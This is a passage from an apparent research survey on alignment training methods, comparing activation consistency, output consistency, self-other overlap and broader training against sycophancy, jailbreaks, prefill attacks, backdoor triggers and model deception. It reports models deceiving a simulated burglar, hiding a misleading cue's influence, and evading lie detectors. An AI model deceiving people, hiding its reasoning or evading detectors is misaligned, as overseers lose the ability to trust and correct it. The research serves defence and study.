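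Retraining gives some evidence for a shared trait. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it briefly on correct answers. Misalignment fell to 0.1% with secure code and to 0.5% with good health advice. In a broader test, every kind of misbehaviour declined, although some didn't return fully to normal. But correct answers might strengthen ordinary assistant behaviour, which would suppress bad traits whether there were one or many. Details of the data can also distort such results. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a quick and apparently lasting recovery depended largely on the length of the training responses. After the researchers matched the lengths, further bad training misaligned the models again.

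Researchers could test this more directly by swapping activations between models and measuring the mix of misbehaviour afterwards. Suppose we replace an early layer's activations in an advice-trained model with those of a code-trained model on the same prompt. If both models have the same trait, the mix of misbehaviour should barely change. If they have different traits, the advice-trained model should start to talk about control and give less harmful advice. Swapping only the shared direction wouldn't distinguish these cases, because it would be interchangeable in both. Haseeb and Tahir couldn't detect such a change with their swaps because they measured only the preference between fixed pairs of responses.

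The clearest sign of several traits, rather than one, would be if removing one direction stopped the medical model's misbehaviour but not the code model's, and removing another did the reverse. Li and colleagues found half of this pattern, since the medical model became less misaligned when they removed its own direction but not when they removed the code model's. Testing the other half requires removing the same two directions from the code model. If only removing its own direction helps, the two models probably misbehave for at least partly different reasons. If removing the medical direction also helps, a shared trait and a shared effect on the output both remain possible, and researchers would have to repeat the removal at earlier layers to distinguish them.

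## Does training two inputs to have the same activations make behaviour consistent?

Developers can also train a model to have the same activations on two inputs, hoping that it will then behave the same way on both. This works for some problems, but training the model to give matching outputs often works at least as well, and both methods can make other problems worse.

### Matching activations and matching outputs

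Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced activation consistency training (ACT). It uses pairs of prompts. The clean prompt is a plain question or request, and the wrapped prompt adds something that should make no difference, such as the user's preferred answer or a role-play meant to get round the model's refusals. The loss is

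$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}\,\big\lVert h_{\theta}(p_{\text{wrapped}})_{t,\ell} - h_{\theta_0}(p_{\text{clean}})_{t,\ell}\big\rVert^2$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights in training and $\theta_0$ for the original weights. The average runs over every layer $\ell$ and over the positions $t$ at the end of the two prompts where the text is identical. Matching more positions made training unstable. Because the targets come from the frozen original model, training can't lower the loss by giving every prompt the same activation.

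The rival method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), comes from earlier work by Chua and colleagues. It trains the model to give the wrapped prompt the same response that the original model gave to the clean prompt. Neither method needs anyone to write good responses, but both assume that the model already handles the clean prompt well.

Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues copied activations from clean prompts into a small Gemma model as it processed the wrapped versions. The model then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copying. When they copied activations at a single layer, it resisted 65% of the time. ACT is meant to build the effect of the full copy into the weights.

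| Model | Resists wrong suggestion: before | ACT | BCT | Jailbreak success: before | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% |

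The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally, but BCT stopped far more jailbreaks than ACT. After the sycophancy training, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by at most 2.5 percentage points under either method. The jailbreak training had larger side effects. On one set of harmless requests that look harmful, Gemini answered 98.1% before training, 73.1% after BCT and 95.2% after ACT.

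### Training a model to treat others like itself

Self-other overlap fine-tuning applies the same idea to honesty. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, based the method on empathy research showing that very altruistic people have more similar brain responses to their own distress and to other people's. They hypothesised that a model that represents itself and others more similarly will deceive others less.

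In the main test, the model is in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room holds an expensive object that both want to steal, another holds a cheap one, and only the model knows which is which. When Bob asks where the expensive object is, pointing to the cheap one counts as deception. The training pairs are sentences about stealing an object and suggesting a room, in which either "you" or "Bob" is both the thief and the person receiving the suggestion. If $a$ is the output of the attention mechanism at one chosen layer, and $n$ is how many numbers it contains, the loss is

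$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SOO}} = \frac{1}{n}\,\big\lVert a(p_{\text{self}}) - a(p_{\text{other}})\big\rVert^2$$

The table shows how often each model deceived Bob before and after training:

| Scenario | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 27B | CalmeRys 78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar, with new objects and rooms | 73.6% → 17.3% | 100% → 9.4% | 100% → 2.7% |
| Seven rewordings (average) | 56.7% → 12.4% | 98.4% → 9.9% | 100% → 0.8% |
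| Escape room | 98.8% → 59.2% | 98.8% → 6.6% | 100% → 0.5% |
| Treasure hunt | 100% → 99.7% | 100% → 0% | 99.6% → 0% |

Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. General ability fell slightly in the two larger models. All three could still usually predict where Bob would look for an object when he and the model had seen it in different places, so training hadn't erased the distinction between self and other.

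These results don't establish that the models became more honest. A model whose goal is to get the expensive object should name the room that contains it when asked to suggest a room to itself. If training makes the model respond to Bob as it would to itself, it will name the same room, which happens to be the honest answer in this test. A better test would have Bob ask for the cheap object. An honest model would then name the room with the cheap object, while a model that had learned only to name the room with the expensive object would mislead him.

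The experiment also lacks a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers. Vaiana told a critic on LessWrong that the paper claims only an improvement over the untrained baseline, not an advantage over other methods. That is a fair defence, but without the comparison we can't tell whether the overlap matters or whether any training towards the same answers would work as well.

### Follow-ups with other models and threats

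Two papers from 2026 reach almost opposite conclusions about which consistency method is better. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, tested five models that reason in writing before they respond. They matched activations at only about six tokens, the formatting that separates the user's message from the model's turn. They then trained a separate attacker against each defended model. ACT held up better than BCT against most of these attackers. With GPT-OSS-20B, for example, the trained attacker succeeded in 57.4% of cases against BCT and 37.0% against ACT, although BCT was better at resisting a fixed set of prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that the model has been asked to process).

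Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* that BCT worked on a wider range of problems than ACT or two variants of ACT that match other internal quantities. Gemma 3 27B can write distressed responses after repeated rejection. ACT and both variants made this worse, while BCT nearly eliminated it. BCT also removed most of the misbehaviour from models that had learned to misbehave only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt.

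BCT and activation matching differed most on prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the opening words of the model's response, such as "Yes, absolutely". BCT stopped these attacks completely, whereas matching activations on them taught the model almost nothing. This is probably because attention only moves information forwards. The prompt comes before the attacker's words, so its activations are the same with and without them, and there is no difference for training to reduce.

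Shah and colleagues' ACT models, which were trained on ordinary jailbreaks, often refused even after reading a prefilled chain of reasoning that favoured compliance, whereas BCT models often complied. ACT can therefore protect against a prefill if training on other pairs has already made the model more likely to refuse, but applying ACT to the prefills themselves can't produce this protection.

Gautam and colleagues also tested whether training on one problem helped with others:

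| Training of Gemma 3 27B | Sycophancy (relative to original) | Jailbreak success | Distress score (0 to 10) | Extra compliance from prefills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy, matching an internal quantity | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks, matching outputs | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Distress, matching outputs | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Training the model to stay calm under rejection raised jailbreak success from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. Training on jailbreaks reduced sycophancy and distress but did not lower jailbreak success on this test, so even these improvements in other behaviours are hard to interpret as one value becoming more consistent.

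### Consistent with what?

A consistency loss rewards agreement between two prompts, whether or not the behaviour they agree on is good. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately gave models one of four faults and then applied each method. The average changes in the rate of each fault, in percentage points, were:

| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
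| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Relying on accidental patterns in the data | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The figures for accidental patterns, and BCT's increase in sycophancy, could be due to chance. ACT's increase is more reliable, since sycophancy fell in only 10% of its runs. Africa and Mani say their results differ from Irpan and colleagues' success because their own models were already sycophantic, so responses to clean prompts were often sycophantic too. This may not be the whole explanation, because the clean prompt in their example only asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and offers no opinion to agree with.

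Consistent outputs can also hide a cue's remaining influence. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that when a misleading cue still changed the model's answer after BCT, the model mentioned the cue less often than before training. This makes sense because the clean response it learned to copy never mentions a cue. Imran and colleagues expect ACT to have the same problem, but they didn't test this.

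Their alternative makes only the rate of a chosen behaviour consistent. Let $p$ be how often the model follows the cue on the wrapped prompt, $p_{\text{ref}}$ how often it gives the same answer on the clean one, and $T$ equal 1 if a particular response follows the cue and 0 if not. The reward for that response is

$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p)$$

If the rates are 40% and 5%, a response that follows the cue gets −0.21 and one that resists it gets +0.14. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model mentions the cue. This method reduced cue-following in both models tested on kinds of cue that were not in the training data, while BCT did so in only one. It also mostly preserved the models' tendency to mention the cue. However, it needs a classifier to compute $T$, so it relies on a label for the behaviour that should stay the same.

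### Is matching necessary or sufficient?

Close activations aren't necessary for consistent behaviour. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy, the distance between its activations on clean and wrapped prompts fell under ACT and rose under BCT, although the two methods worked about equally well. In the same model, Gautam and colleagues found that BCT shifted activations in a different direction than the three methods that match internal quantities did.

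But the model could still represent what matters in the same way after BCT. Suppose only the first of two coordinates affects how the later layers respond to the user's suggestion. If the difference between the clean and wrapped activations changes from (2, 1) to (0, 4), the distance rises from about 2.2 to 4, but the suggestion no longer has any effect. BCT is therefore evidence against using overall closeness as the criterion, but not against using a criterion based on how the later layers use the activations. Testing whether a model meets the second criterion would require swapping the relevant part of the activations between the two prompts.

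Self-other overlap gives weaker evidence of the same kind. In Gemma 2, the average distance between self and other activations in the layers' small networks was 0.527 both before and after training, although deception fell by about 90 percentage points. Carauleanu and colleagues then checked the outputs of the attention mechanisms, where the distance had fallen from 11 to 7.67. Those outputs are closer to what they had trained on, so the fall is weak evidence that the overlap had spread through the model.

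Whether matching activations is enough to make behaviour consistent depends on which activations match. If the activation at the last position of the prompt matched exactly after the last layer, the model would assign the same probabilities to the first token of its response. Later tokens could still differ, because the model can still attend to the flattery or jailbreak text earlier in the prompt, which ACT doesn't cover. Prefill attacks are a clearer counterexample, since every activation in the prompt matches and the model still responds differently.

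Mistral's failure on the treasure hunt is weaker evidence that matching activations isn't enough to make behaviour consistent, because Carauleanu and colleagues don't report how closely the self and other activations matched in that scenario. The model may have deceived Bob despite matched activations, or the training may not have matched them there. Either way, matching activations on one set of pairs didn't guarantee honesty on another.

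### When the score becomes the target

A similarity score is evidence of shared processing only if a model without shared processing would probably score worse. Suppose that, before any training to match activations, 80% of models that handle two contexts consistently have closely matched activations, compared with 10% of models that don't. A close match is then eight times as likely in a consistent model. If the training raises these figures to 99% and 95%, a close match is little evidence either way. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

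Carauleanu and colleagues used self-other overlap first as a measure and then as a training target in experiments with simple game-playing agents. One agent had been rewarded in training for luring another player to a false goal, and the other had not. Averaged over at least 500 episodes, overlap distinguished the two agents perfectly. Carauleanu and colleagues suggest that such a measure could be hard to fake. They then trained the deceptive agent to increase its overlap. After that, high overlap could no longer show that the agent was honest, because training would have raised it either way. The better evidence is that the agent afterwards moved much more like the honest one.

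Training against a lie detector carries the same risk. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that it can make a model either honest or better at evading the detector. Such training reduced deception when the detector caught most lies, when the model learned from responses generated beforehand rather than its own latest ones, and when a strong penalty kept its outputs close to the original model's. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* describes using the detector only to label training examples, which makes the model less likely to learn activations that evade it. ACT and self-other overlap lack this safeguard because they adjust the activations directly to improve the score.

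Researchers can still get useful evidence from pairs they kept out of training, because nothing directly forced those activations to match. The evidence is more useful when the pairs differ more from the training pairs. New questions with the same flattering sentence test very little, because a model could learn to ignore that one sentence. A new kind of pressure tests more, and behaviour in a new context tests more still. Such behaviour would be informative even if the activations had matched perfectly. Shah and colleagues' trained attackers are a good example, because they searched for whatever the training pairs had missed.

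If training has made two activations identical, swapping them can't change the output, so a researcher has to swap activations between inputs that should differ, such as a harmful request and a harmless one.

### Broader training instead of pairs

*Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post, proposes training on a wider range of situations. It compares alignment to teaching a network to recognise forks. A network trained on forks with three and five tines may recognise one with four, but it could well fail on a wooden fork with two. By the same reasoning, training a model as a chatbot gives little assurance about how it would act if it had far more power.

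The post suggests broadening the data by adding new kinds of decision, such as whether to help a user copy the model's weights out of the developer's control, or what to do when an argument seems to show that the model's real goal is something else. It also suggests varying details that shouldn't matter, such as the setting and the length of the conversation. The post cites a 2016 project in which varying the colours, lighting and furniture in a simulation greatly helped an image-based flight controller work in the real world.

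For consistent values, this has a clear advantage over a pairing loss. Pairs specify that two situations should get the same treatment, but not what that treatment should be or where it should stop applying. Training on suitable responses to both rejection and dangerous requests could teach a model to stay calm in the first case and refuse in the second. The CoinRun results also support training on a broader range of situations, since a little variation in where the coin appeared made the agent much less likely to run past it.

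The approaches can be combined, because BCT with many kinds of wrapper is a form of broader training. Researchers could test which part matters by training copies of one model on equal amounts of data, some on a few contexts with a pairing loss and others on many contexts with ordinary training, and then comparing them in contexts that none of them had seen.

The post acknowledges that little research has directly tested broader training on alignment. It also warns that the training could backfire if it conflicts with the rest of what a model has learned. If most training rewards seeking power and a small part teaches the model to describe itself as a harmless assistant, a capable model might conclude that the description is wrong. Broad training could also produce a separate habit for each context instead of one value that covers them all, and the two would look the same until the model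 met a context the training had left out.
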